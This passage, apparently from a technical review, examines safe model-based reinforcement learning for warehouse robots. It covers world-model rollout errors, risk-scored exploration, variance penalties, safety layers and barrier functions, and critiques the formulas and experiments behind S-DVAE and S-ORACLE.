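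This is *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder returns the prior whatever its input, so the code carries no information. It can affect all or part of the code. Small objects, which in a warehouse are the robots, are the most vulnerable because they change few cells.

In this example, the taxi is worth encoding only when β is below about 0.2. If the program averages the squared error over the 121 cells instead of summing it, the threshold drops to about 0.0017. Replacing the sum with a mean could therefore make every robot disappear from the predictions while the average error per cell still looks tiny.

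In DVAE, the action passes through the same code as the state, so collapse can erase the action too. The model then predicts the same future whether the taxi brakes or drives on, and the agent has no reason to brake. An engineer can test for this by giving the model the same state with each possible action and checking whether the predictions differ.

### What ORACLE adds

ORACLE replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on what has happened so far. Its core is a *recurrent state-space model*, which in its usual form has three parts:

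- a memory, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), updated from the previous memory, code and action
- a prior, p(zₜ | hₜ), which predicts the code before the new observation xₜ arrives
- a posterior, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), which gives the code once the observation is known

Suppose a taxi drives behind an obstacle and could come out on either side. The prior gives each side a probability of one half. When the taxi reappears, the posterior concentrates on the correct side. When the program trains inside the model, it has no real observations, so it has to draw its codes from the prior. The loss therefore includes the divergence between the posterior and the prior, which pulls the prior towards the posterior.

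*Dreaming* (2020) explains how to train variational autoencoders on sequences like this. Training maximises the *evidence lower bound*, which never exceeds the log-probability the model gives to the recorded observations. The bound rewards accurate reconstruction at each step and subtracts the divergence between posterior and prior. Maximising it amounts to minimising the variational autoencoder's loss, with a learned prior instead of the fixed bell curve.

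A learned prior reduces the penalty for using codes but does not rule out collapse. If the taxi can be in only two cells, encoding which one adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss when β = 1, instead of 4.8. Without that information, the decoder draws a half-strength taxi in each cell, for a squared error of 0.5. Leaving the information out therefore still gives a lower loss, and the agent then trains in a world with two faint taxis instead of a solid one.

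ORACLE also replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a *codebook*, a fixed-size list of learned codes. The encoder therefore can't lower its loss by passing pure noise to the decoder, which makes posterior collapse less likely. But a codebook can still fail if the network uses only a few of its entries. A taxi one cell away and a taxi two cells away may then share an entry, so the model can't distinguish a near miss from a safe distance. Wang and colleagues note that models with compressed states can merge or lose information about hazards in this way, and that a state can contain enough information to predict rewards but too little to choose a safe action.

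Two more networks predict the reward and the distance to the goal. The table gives the loss terms in their standard forms, where e is the encoder's output and c is the nearest codebook entry.

| Term | Standard form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Squared error between predicted and recorded observation | Keeps the predicted picture accurate |
| Divergence | KL(posterior ‖ prior) | Teaches the prior to predict without an observation |
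| Codebook | ‖e − c‖², adjusting only c | Moves entries towards the codes the encoder produces |
| Commitment | ‖e − c‖², adjusting only e | Keeps the encoder's output near an entry |
| Reward | Squared error of the predicted reward | Lets the agent score its actions inside the model |
| Distance | Squared error of the predicted steps to the goal | Gives the agent guidance before the reward arrives |

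Recordings can supply the distances. A state 12 ticks before a delivery gets the label 12, so the agent can tell at every tick whether it is making progress. But these labels measure how long the existing controller took, including a six-tick detour if it always makes one. They also don't measure danger, and the shortest way to the port may lead through the busiest junction. The safety-aware version, S-ORACLE, adds a risk term to the reward.

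### How prediction errors grow

A model that predicts one step well can still go badly wrong over many steps, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose every step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same bound in an approximate form. How fast the bound grows depends on L. With L = 1.05, it grows exponentially, from about 13ε after 10 steps to about 2,600ε after 100. With L = 1, the sum is Hε, so it rises from 10ε to 100ε. With L = 0.9, earlier errors shrink with each step, and the bound never exceeds 10ε.

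Andersen's dissertation reports that the error in the group's predictions grows between 10 and 100 steps. It rises from 0.34 to 25.1 in an 11-by-11 Deep Warehouse, and from 2.72 to 256 in a one-against-one game of Deep RTS, where every pixel of the predicted screen is wrong by step 100.

The dissertation calls this growth exponential, but the errors in its table grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. Squared growth would multiply the error by 100 over this range, and the actual factors are 74 and 94. The warehouse figure is better evidence because the Deep RTS error may have reached its maximum once every pixel was wrong. At 200 steps, the warehouse error would be about 90 if it continued along the same power curve, but about 3,000 on an exponential curve through the same two points.

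Squared growth is expected if errors add up without amplifying each other (L = 1), because the error then grows in proportion to the number of steps and a squared-error measure grows with the square of that number. The error in the agent's estimate of its total reward can grow at the same rate, and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for the predicted return. If the reward prediction is off by 1 unit at the first step, 2 at the second and so on, the total is off by 55 after 10 steps and 5,050 after 100, about 92 times as much.

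The type of model also affects how quickly the error grows. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four models on simple physical tasks. MoSim, which computes each state only from the one before, predicted well over short periods, but its error then grew exponentially. The total error of the other three changed much less as the number of steps increased.

Average error is an incomplete measure of safety because a model that misplaces an empty bin can have the same score as one that misplaces a taxi in the agent's path.

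### Three steps or forty

The length of a *rollout*, an uninterrupted run inside the model, is therefore one of the designer's most important choices. The dissertation uses 3, 30 or 40 steps. The next table gives the errors at these lengths, estimated from power curves through the reported values at 10 and 100 steps. The last column shows the share of the discounted return within the rollout if γ is 0.99 and every tick brings the same reward.

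| Steps | Error in Deep Warehouse | Error in Deep RTS | Share of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (estimated) | 0.04 | 0.25 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.72 | 10% |
| 30 (estimated) | 2.7 | 24 | 26% |
| 40 (estimated) | 4.5 | 42 | 33% |
| 100 | 25.1 | 256 | 63% |

A three-step rollout is accurate but covers very little of the future. For the other 97 per cent, the agent relies on a learned estimate of how good the final state is. If that estimate ignores collisions, the agent may miss one just beyond the rollout. For example, a taxi that starts at six cells per tick and slows by one cell per tick every tick covers 12 cells in three ticks and needs another three ticks to stop. Forty steps are enough to cross an 11-by-11 grid from one corner to the opposite one and back at one cell per tick, but the prediction is then more than a hundred times less accurate than after three steps.

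DVAE-2 starts each rollout from a recorded state, so that errors do not build up over a whole episode. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), this method, called branched rollouts, prevents long-horizon errors while still greatly reducing the amount of real experience needed. Andersen and colleagues found that shorter rollouts led to better policies but made learning less sample-efficient.

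Short rollouts also limit which states the agent can practise in. With three-step rollouts, it never gets more than three actions away from a state the existing controller reached. Once it controls a real robot, it may be in unfamiliar states after ten actions. Longer rollouts would let it practise in those states, but the model probably wasn't trained on them either.

To judge whether a policy is ready, Andersen and colleagues cite a bound of the form η ≥ η̂ − C, where η is the policy's real return, η̂ is its return in the model, and C is a margin that depends on the model's error. If a policy's return in the model is 9 and C is 2, its real return will be at least 7. If the existing controller's real return is 8, the new policy needs a return above 10 in the model before the bound guarantees an improvement. Because the bound applies to average return, a policy can satisfy it and still collide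 more often than the old controller.

Newer methods make longer rollouts practical. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer rollouts, within the range tested, led to better policies for robot arms. The reward in these tasks depends only on final success, so a short rollout often ends before the agent learns anything. The paper's training method kept predictions usable for 100 steps, while an older type of model's predictions were severely corrupted by then.

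*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses an ensemble of 100 models, compared with about five in earlier work. It also normalises the values inside each network, which limits how much the predicted state can change per step, so errors grow at most in proportion to the number of steps.

The model can also take fewer, longer steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares a model that needs up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead with one that does it in a single step. The small steps were more accurate up to one second, and the single large step was more accurate from 1.5 seconds on. But large steps can miss collisions in a warehouse, because two robots can cross paths and separate again within two seconds, and the model predicts only their final positions.

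According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several remedies reduce compounding errors but none eliminates them.

### World models in 2025 and 2026

Dreamer 4 follows the same procedure as the Agder group on a much larger scale. Hafner and colleagues fitted its model to 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, then trained the agent entirely inside that model. The agent's hardest goal was to mine a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It mined one in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 one-hour episodes and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29 per cent. It was the first agent to mine a diamond without practising in the real game.

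During training, Dreamer 4 loses reward for straying far from a policy that imitates the recorded players. This keeps it in situations like those the model was trained on. In a warehouse, the same restriction would keep a new agent close to the existing controller, but it would also limit how much the agent could improve on it.

Hafner and colleagues also tested the model itself by letting a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds. A model with the same limit would lose its record of a blocked cell soon after the robot turned away from it.

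Another of their experiments bears on the coverage problem. They trained the model on video from all parts of Minecraft but included the player's actions only for the ordinary landscape. It still predicted the effects of actions in the lava-filled Nether and one other region with 76 to 80 per cent of the accuracy it had when trained with all the actions. A model trained without video of the Nether did poorly there. A warehouse could therefore make some use of camera footage of past accidents even if nobody logged the robots' commands.

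For strategy games, the closest counterpart to the Agder models is StarWM. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, recorded a scripted program playing against the game's built-in opponent. They used about 50,000 examples to train a language model that reads a description of the game and the planned actions, then predicts what the player will see five seconds later. They compared it with a baseline that simply assumes nothing will change. Lower numbers are better:

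| Prediction error | StarWM | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals in stock | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Progress of construction and training, in percentage points | 0.43 | 24.81 |
| Position of own forces | 3.46 | 8.37 |
| Position of enemy forces | 18.09 | 16.13 |

StarWM predicts the player's own side well, but its enemy predictions are slightly worse than assuming nothing moves. Adding earlier observations helped only a little. The other taxis in a warehouse resemble the player's own side, provided the log includes their orders. A technician who steps onto the grid is more like the enemy, because the log doesn't include the technician's plans.

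Zhang and colleagues use StarWM to check decisions during play, whereas the Agder group uses its models for training. A language model proposes an action, StarWM predicts the result, and the language model can then revise the action. Against the built-in opponent at level 7, this raised the larger of two language models from 4 wins in 20 games to 10. With the smaller one, a decision took nearly 12 seconds on average, while the game was paused. On a grid that keeps running, the five seconds that StarWM predicts would pass before the decision arrived.

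Six and colleagues have a language model write the dynamics model as an ordinary computer program, which makes predictions without a neural network, and revise it wherever its predictions disagree with the recordings. Ten hand-picked recordings per task were enough to start from, and the resulting agent competed with deep reinforcement learning agents that had trained for 330 times as many episodes. The method works less well when the researchers withhold the meaning of objects and actions, so it depends heavily on the language model's prior knowledge. It also needs a description of the state as labelled objects, which a warehouse control system usually has. An engineer can read the program's rule for what happens when two robots enter the same cell and correct it by hand.

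## Training the agent to avoid risk

Practising in a learned model does not by itself make an agent avoid risk. Soft safety methods lower the score of a risky action so the agent picks it less often, while hard methods block or change an action before a machine carries it out. The Agder group's two safety-aware methods, S-DVAE and S-ORACLE, are both soft.

### Scoring actions by risk

S-DVAE chooses actions by *risk-directed exploration*, which Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, developed for agents that must survive while they learn. The agent gives each available action a risk score:

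Ψ = wH − (1 − w) · E[R] / max|E[R]|

H is the *entropy* of the action's outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are. It is zero if only one outcome is possible and ln 2, or about 0.69, if two are equally likely. E[R] is the expected reward. Dividing it by the largest absolute expected reward of any available action gives a number between −1 and 1. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much unpredictability counts compared with reward.

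The agent then combines the risk score with π, the probability its policy gives to the action:

U = ρ(1 − Ψ) + (1 − ρ)π

At ρ = 0 the agent follows its policy and ignores risk, and at ρ = 1 it considers only risk. Law's version uses the action's estimated long-term value instead of π.

Suppose a robot can take a clear lane, A, for a certain reward of 0.6, or a busy lane, B, with two equally likely outcomes and an average reward of 1. With w = 0.6 and ρ = 0.75, the scores are:

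| | Clear lane (A) | Busy lane (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy probability π | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Entropy H | 0 | 0.69 |
| Risk Ψ | 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24 | 0.6 × 0.69 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.02 |
| Score U | 0.75 × 1.24 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 1.01 | 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.91 |

The clear lane wins, although the busy one pays more on average and the policy preferred it.

A higher score makes the robot more likely to choose a lane but doesn't guarantee it. Law turns scores into choices with the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(U/τ), where U is the action's score and the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. At τ = 0.05, the value in Law's experiments, the robot takes the clear lane about 86 per cent of the time and the busy lane the other 14 per cent. Taking the busy lane 14 per cent of the time would be far too often if it led to a collision.

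Entropy also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes are. Rewards of 0.9 and 1.1 have the same entropy as rewards of −98 and 100, if the two outcomes in each pair are equally likely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision has an entropy of about 0.008, roughly 1 per cent of that of a coin toss. The formula therefore relies on the reward term to account for rare disasters.

Law tested the method on grids of 20 by 20 cells with cliffs. Moves went as intended 80 per cent of the time; otherwise, the agent slipped into a neighbouring cell. When the agent had a perfect model of the grid, middle values of ρ worked best. At ρ = 1, it had no reason to seek the goal, so it wandered for about 40,000 steps per episode and still ended about 70 per cent of its training episodes by falling off a cliff. This amounts to about one fall in 57,000 steps, so a failure rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher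 states whether it is per episode or per step.

Results were weaker when the agent had to learn its model, as it does in S-DVAE. The agent needed twice as many episodes to reach the same training score, and near a cliff its final policy could be worse than one learned with ordinary Boltzmann selection.

The score is also limited by how few future steps it covers. Law's basic formula covers only the next step, and the experiments used a version that covers two. A fast taxi takes longer than two ticks to stop, so even the two-step version could detect an obstacle too late. In their 2020 paper on grid warehouses, Andersen and colleagues replace the immediate reward with the expected return, which also covers later collisions if the model predicts them.

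### Which setting is the careful one

Lowering w from 0.6 to 0.01 reverses the choice of lane. The clear lane now scores 1.27 and the busy lane 1.66. The choice switches at a w of about 0.49. With w near zero, the risk score depends almost entirely on average reward rather than unpredictability, so the agent acts as if it were risk-neutral. Similarly, the agent in Law's experiments learned to stay far from a slippery patch when all the weight was on entropy, and passed much closer when none was.

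Andersen's dissertation nevertheless describes low w as the safer setting, as does the 2020 paper. The 2020 paper's three configurations, from supposedly safest to least safe, are w = 0.01 with ρ = 0.99, w = 0.3 with ρ = 0.7, and w = 0.5 with ρ = 0.5. (The paper uses α for ρ.) All three choose the busy lane in the example, and the supposedly safest does so by the widest margin, 0.39, compared with 0.17 and 0.13 for the other two.

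Andersen and colleagues write that a higher w indicates more risk because behaviour is less deterministic. They seem to confuse the risk score with the agent's response to it. Raising w raises the busy lane's risk score, but the agent then avoids that lane.

The 2020 paper's formula for U also differs from the dissertation's. It adds Ψ instead of 1 − Ψ, so riskier actions score higher. With w = 0.6 and ρ = 0.75, the busy lane then scores about 0.19 and the clear lane about −0.1. With w = 0.01, a certain crash with an expected return of −1 would score higher than both lanes. The missing "1 −" is probably a misprint, since the surrounding text describes a preference for safe actions and Law's original formula includes it.

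The definition of H is a less obvious problem. In the 2020 paper, H is the entropy of the policy, meaning how random the agent's own choices are, whereas Law measures how random an action's outcomes are. Policy entropy has a single value for each state, so it is the same for both lanes and cancels out when the agent compares them. The agent would therefore prefer the busy lane at every value of w.

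The code used in the experiments may not have matched the printed formulas. Anyone repeating the work should vary w and ρ separately, since the three published configurations always change both. A low failure rate at w = 0.01 could also result from less exploration, since an agent that makes fewer random moves has fewer accidents even if it doesn't weigh risk.

Andersen and colleagues also depart from Law by putting U into the Q-learning update in place of the reward. Law used U only to choose actions and left the agent's value estimates alone, so that they would still reflect each action's long-term value. If the dissertation's version of U went into the same update, nearly every tick would give a reward of about 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that never finished its delivery could collect a return of about 100, so the safety score would reward delay.

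### Staying where the model predicts well

S-DVAE's other safety technique is *negated curiosity*. A curious agent earns extra reward in states its dynamics model predicts badly, because it has something to learn there. Andersen and colleagues want the opposite in a warehouse, where a badly predicted state may be a dangerous one. They measure curiosity as half the squared difference between the predicted and actual next state:

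Cu = ½‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

The stated aim is to minimise Cu, but the formula in both the dissertation and the 2020 paper is U + ρCu. This raises the score of a badly predicted action, so an agent built from the printed formula would be an ordinary curious agent. Suppose Cu is 0.1 for the clear lane and 0.4 for the busy one. Adding ρCu to the scores in the table gives 1.08 for the clear lane and 1.21 for the busy one, so the agent picks the busy lane. Subtracting it gives 0.93 and 0.61, so the agent picks the clear lane.

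Even with the sign corrected, the agent can calculate this error only after it has acted and seen the real next state. Inside the learned model it never sees a real next state, so it has to estimate the error, for example from similar recorded transitions or from the disagreement between several models.

Gehring and Precup, in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, similarly argue that, to stay safe, an agent should seek states where the effects of its actions are easier to predict. They calculate predictability from the temporal-difference error, the gap between the return the agent expected and its new estimate one step later. Because this measure is based on returns, it would not make a robot avoid a flashing lamp that makes its next camera image hard to predict but has no effect on the return.

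A low prediction error doesn't mean that an action is safe. If the model has learned exactly what happens when a robot hits a wall, driving into the wall has a Cu of zero. Andersen and colleagues describe their method as a CMDP, but its only constraint is on the model's prediction error. The reward still has to teach the agent to avoid any crash that the model predicts well.

They also use a rule for recordings that contain no accidents. While the existing controller runs, they count every action it does not choose as unsafe, unless it chooses that action on a later visit to the same state. Driving into an occupied cell therefore still counts as unsafe, even if the log contains no collision.

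The rule also counts good alternatives as unsafe if the old controller was never recorded taking them. In a state the controller has visited once, four of a robot's five actions count as unsafe. More recording won't change that if the controller always makes the same choice in the same state. Applied strictly, the rule would allow the new agent only to imitate the old controller.

### S-ORACLE's reward and its five votes

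S-ORACLE changes the reward the agent receives inside the model. According to the dissertation, the new reward is

R − Var(R) + (1 − C),

where R is the predicted reward, Var(R) its variance and C the predicted distance to the goal. The last term needs scaling, because an unscaled distance of 12 ticks would contribute −11 and could swamp a delivery reward of 1.

The variance term is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards, because variance grows with the square of the reward. Suppose a route earns 1 for a delivery but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, which earns −10. Its average reward is 0.99 and its variance is 0.12, so it scores 0.87 before the distance term. The agent prefers it to a safe detour that earns 0.8. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the agent cautious enough to prefer the detour. The risky route's average becomes 9.9 and its variance 12.1, so it scores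 −2.2, while the detour scores 8.

S-ORACLE also trains five agents, which vote on what to do. If each agent independently makes a dangerous choice 10 per cent of the time, three or more of them do so only about 0.9 per cent of the time. But agents that train in the same dynamics model are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can drive through its neighbour, all five may vote to do it.

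For dangerous moves, an engineer could require the agents to approve unanimously rather than by majority. If five independent agents each miss 10 per cent of hazards, all five will miss the same hazard only once in 100,000 times. But the robot will also stop unnecessarily more often. If each agent brakes needlessly 5 per cent of the time, at least one of them will do so 23 per cent of the time.

### What a variance penalty misses

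Variance measures how much the predicted rewards differ, which is a poor guide to danger. The table compares three routes by R − Var(R), leaving out the distance term. The first route has a delivery reward of 0.5 or 1.5, depending on which order comes up. The second is the route with a rare collision. The third leads straight through another robot, but the model's training data contains no collisions, so it predicts a normal delivery.

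| Route | Predicted average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, with a variable reward | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One collision in a thousand trips | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Through another robot | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The scores rank the routes in reverse order of safety. A larger collision penalty would correct the position of the second route but not the third, because the model predicts no collision on the third route. Law also warns that variance can understate the risk from rare but severe events.

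One problem with variance is that it can mix two kinds of uncertainty. *Weight a moment* (Zaghw, Dayan and Antonov, 2026) distinguishes objective uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcomes, from subjective uncertainty, which comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. More data reduces subjective uncertainty but doesn't make a random order book predictable.

With several models, an engineer can separate the two:

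total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' average predictions

If all five models assign equal probability to rewards of 0.5 and 1.5 on the first route, the whole variance of 0.25 lies within the models. If four models predict a reward of 1 for the third route and the fifth predicts −10, the variance between them is 19.4, which is a clear warning. If all five predict 1 for that route, the variance between them is zero, so the agent gets no warning.

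Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues keep track of ignorance more directly, with the aim of bounding safety violations at any point during learning. Their agent updates its beliefs about the probability of each outcome as it explores, and estimates both the risk of an action and how uncertain that risk is. In its simplest form, this amounts to counting. Suppose the agent begins with one imaginary safe outcome and one imaginary collision for every action:

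| Experience with an action | Estimated collision risk | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Never tried | 50% | 29 points |
| 50 uses, no collisions | 1.9% | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 uses, 20 collisions | 2.1% | 0.5 points |

The last two actions have nearly the same estimated risk, but the estimate is much less certain for the one the agent has tried only 50 times. An untried action starts with a high estimated risk, whereas a neural network might rate it as safe by generalizing from the safe actions in the log. However, counting works only if situations recur, and exact arrangements of a whole fleet rarely do. The designer would have to group situations by a few features, such as whether the next cell is occupied, and the agent could miss a danger that depends on a feature left out.

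### A layer that corrects each action

Hard methods enforce safety limits whichever action the agent chooses. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) add a *safety layer* to the end of the policy network. This layer changes the chosen action as little as necessary to keep a measured quantity, such as a temperature or a distance, within its limit.

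The layer relies on a linear prediction of what the action will do:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa

Here c is the quantity to be kept below a limit C, a is the action, and g(s) is how strongly each part of the action affects c in the present state. A neural network learns g from recorded transitions. If μ is the policy's action, the corrected action is

a* = μ − λg, with λ = max(0, (gᵀμ + c − C) / gᵀg).

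Suppose a taxi is 1.3 metres behind another and must stay at least 1 metre away. Full thrust closes the gap by 0.5 metres per tick. The engineer makes c the negative of the gap to turn the minimum distance into an upper limit, so c = −1.3, C = −1 and g = 0.5. The policy outputs a thrust of 0.9, which would leave a gap of 0.85 metres. The formula gives λ = (0.45 − 1.3 + 1) / 0.25 = 0.6, and the layer reduces the thrust to 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. The gap then shrinks to exactly 1 metre. The layer would not change a thrust of 0.5, which would leave a gap of 1.05 metres.

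This takes three lines of code and very little computing time. Unlike learning from penalties, it doesn't require examples of collisions. The layer has to learn how thrust changes the gap, and ordinary trips provide plenty of evidence of that.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in simulations where an object had to stay inside a bounded region. The agent never broke a constraint during reinforcement learning, and it learned faster than without the layer. But the violation count excludes an earlier stage, in which they trained g on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Each episode ended at a time limit or when the object broke a constraint. The researchers argue that a real plant could supply such data from its logs, since operators often have a conservative backup controller that takes over when something goes wrong.

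The method makes several assumptions:

- The action is a continuous quantity, such as thrust, and its effect is close to linear over one step.
- Only one constraint matters at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this reasonable for obstacles, because usually only one is nearest, and suggest merging two walls into a single constraint on the smaller distance.
- Some safe action always exists. A taxi squeezed between one that is stopping ahead and one that is closing in behind may have none.
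- The agent can avoid danger by changing its action in one step or a few.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet in a warehouse. If a taxi needs six cells to stop and has only five free cells ahead, the layer can detect the danger but can't prevent the crash. Dalal and colleagues leave slack in their limits to allow for inertia. But six cells of slack would be more than half the width of an 11-by-11 grid, and a slow taxi needs far less.

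### Making sure the robot can stop

A better safety signal includes the taxi's speed. If a taxi can lower its speed v by one cell per tick every tick, its braking distance is v(v − 1)/2 cells. Its safety margin is therefore

h = free cells ahead − v(v − 1)/2.

When the taxi brakes, it moves v − 1 cells and its remaining braking distance also falls by v − 1, so the margin h stays the same. If h is zero or more, braking is therefore always a safe option. A filter can let the agent take any action that leaves h at zero or above, and brake otherwise.

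For example, a taxi at speed four with ten free cells ahead has a margin of four. Holding its speed leaves six free cells and a margin of zero, so the filter allows it. Accelerating to five would leave five free cells, but the taxi would need ten to stop at that speed, so the filter blocks it. On the next tick, the taxi has to brake, and it covers three, two and then one cell before stopping just short of the obstacle.

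A *control barrier function* is negative in every catastrophic state, and from any state where it is non-negative, at least one action keeps it non-negative. The agent can explore freely within the non-negative states, even with an untrained policy.

The guarantee holds only if the numbers are right. If worn brakes lowered the speed only every second tick, the same taxi would cover 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 cells before stopping. If its position report were one tick late, it could also be four cells further along than reported. If the obstacle is a second taxi approaching at the same speed, the two need 12 free cells between them even with perfect brakes, and both have to brake. An engineer can use pessimistic values for all of these, but the robots then have to keep further apart and will deliver fewer bins.

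A different kind of guarantee uses a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step under a given policy, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If no catastrophic state has a value below some threshold, a system that starts below that threshold never reaches one. The policy's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it leads back to the target. Andersen and colleagues describe a method by Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) that gradually expands this region through careful exploration and shrinks it when feedback points towards a catastrophic state.

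According to Dalal and colleagues, that method requires knowledge of the particular system and applies to deterministic control with a discretised state space. It also requires a Lipschitz condition, which limits how abruptly the functions involved can change. This limit is needed because a program can check only a finite set of states and has to infer what happens between them.

Suppose the function falls by at least 0.1 at every checked state, and the checked states are 0.01 apart. No state is then more than 0.005 from a checked one along any dimension. The guarantee also holds between checked states if the size of the fall changes by less than 20 per unit of distance. If a neural network allows it to change by 1,000 per unit, the checked states have to be 50 times closer together. With four state variables, that requires about six million times as many checks.

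Lyapunov functions suit a plant that should settle at a fixed point, such as a cooling system that holds a steady temperature. A barrier function is usually the more natural choice for warehouse robots, which get new destinations all day and mainly need to stay out of each other's way.

### Filters for a whole fleet

Dalal and colleagues describe safety as simpler when an agent has a fixed list of actions, because a classifier trained on recorded data can rule out the unsafe ones. By contrast, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes barrier functions and shields as hard to apply directly to power grids, because grid actions are discrete and combinatorial and violations are costly.

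A program can easily check the five actions of one warehouse robot, but not every combination of actions for a whole fleet. The power-grid paper combines a hierarchy of decisions with a run-time safety shield, and reports that this structure works on grids of other sizes without retraining. In a warehouse, a learned agent might similarly assign routes while a simple filter on each robot checks its next move. The filter can prevent collisions, but two robots may still stop face to face in a corridor and stay there until a higher-level controller resolves the deadlock.

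Newer constrained algorithms still need a filter. The constrained methods that Coursey and colleagues tested in 2026 limit an average cost, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the probability of an unsafe tick during a trip. Both can make a policy safer overall, but neither checks the action a robot is about to take. Dalal and colleagues make the same objection to constrained policy optimisation, which keeps a policy within its limits only on average and under certain assumptions.

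Most warehouses already have part of a filter. Andersen and colleagues point out that safe operating limits are trivial to build into a hand-written controller. An engineer who replaces that controller with a learned agent can keep those limits and check every action against them. Older evidence suggests that built-in rules also speed up learning. Law describes navigation experiments by Singh and colleagues (1994) in which agents without built-in collision avoidance needed 2,000 times as many trials to reach the same performance and hit walls more than 200 times.

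The training program has to record the filter's corrections. Suppose the agent requests a thrust of 0.9 and the filter reduces it to 0.6. If the program stores the good result under 0.9, the agent learns that 0.9 was safe and will keep requesting it. Storing the corrected action prevents this, and a small penalty for each correction discourages the agent from relying on the filter. The engineer should also log how often the filter intervenes, because an agent that has no collisions but needs a thousand corrections a day is safe only if the filter estimates its braking ability accurately.

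## What the experiments found

In most of the Agder group's experiments, S-DVAE and S-ORACLE were safer than the agents they competed with. However, those agents either ignored risk or came from the group itself, and the safety score used for S-ORACLE mixes collisions with other penalties.

### S-DVAE against DQN and PPO

Andersen and colleagues ended their 2019 paper by asking how to ensure that an agent acts within defined safety limits, and S-DVAE was the group's first attempt at an answer. In a dissertation, Andersen tested it in 100 trials of 1,000 episodes, at three risk settings, alongside ordinary DQN and PPO agents. S-DVAE failed less often than either in most environments, but in some its training diverged, meaning it became unstable instead of settling on a policy.

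A hundred trials is a large number for deep reinforcement learning, where many papers report five or ten. The extra trials are useful because a few diverging runs can dominate an average. Suppose 90 S-DVAE runs cause 10 failures each, the other 10 diverge and cause 500 each, and every PPO run causes 40. S-DVAE would then average 59 failures, which is worse than PPO, although its median would be 10. Any failure rate should be reported with the share of runs that diverged, because a warehouse would train its controller only once and its operator would want to know that one run in ten goes badly.

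University of Agder's *Advances in Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Strategy Games* (2022), the notice of the dissertation's defence, describes both methods as improving safety during learning. A low number of failures during training is weak evidence that the finished agent is safe. Suppose PPO fails in half of its first 200 episodes and in 1 per cent of the remaining 800, for a total of 108 failures. An agent that fails in 5 per cent of all 1,000 episodes has only 50 failures, but its failure rate at the end of training is five times PPO's. If both continue at their final rates, their totals will be equal after another 1,450 episodes, or about a day and a half on a grid with a thousand trips a day.

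It is also unclear which part of S-DVAE made it safer. DQN and PPO learn by exploring the game itself, while S-DVAE trains inside a learned model, where a crash does no harm. An agent trained in the same model without the risk score might have failed just as rarely. Plain DVAE would have been the right comparison. Comparing the three risk settings can't answer the question, because all of them use the risk score.

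Prior knowledge may be another difference between the agents. Andersen and colleagues say in their 2020 journal article that the method needs none, but that a designer can add knowledge of catastrophic states. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning for Agents in Industrial Grid-Warehousing*, a conference paper on the same method, Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2020) list external knowledge as part of the method. If S-DVAE starts with a list of dangerous cells and PPO has to discover them by driving into them, PPO will fail more often even if it explores just as carefully. A fair test would give the list to both agents or to neither.

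Both 2020 papers report performance similar to that of model-free agents, but they describe the safety result differently. The conference paper claims a "substantially lower risk of entering catastrophic states", a statement about frequency that fits the experiments. The journal article's abstract mentions "maintaining safety during training", but fewer failures are not enough to support that claim. Later in the article, Andersen and colleagues say more carefully that a constraint doesn't guarantee safety in the short term, because it is hard to find starting parameters that already satisfy it. An agent is therefore least protected before it is trained.

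### S-ORACLE in the maze and the warehouse

Andersen tested the safety of S-ORACLE in Lava-Maze and Deep Warehouse, on grids of 11 by 11, 22 by 22 and 41 by 41 cells. One set of tests compared it with PPO when it learned from its own exploration, and the other compared it with DVAE when it learned from an existing controller. S-ORACLE had the better safety score, but its advantage shrank as the grid grew.

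The two sets of tests suit different operators. An operator without a working controller has to let the agent explore, and needs to know how much it will break. Operators who already have one need to know whether the agent is safer than the program it would replace. Beating DVAE doesn't show this, since both agents could be worse than the hand-written program. One extra experiment could compare them by running the controller on the same orders and scoring it the same way.

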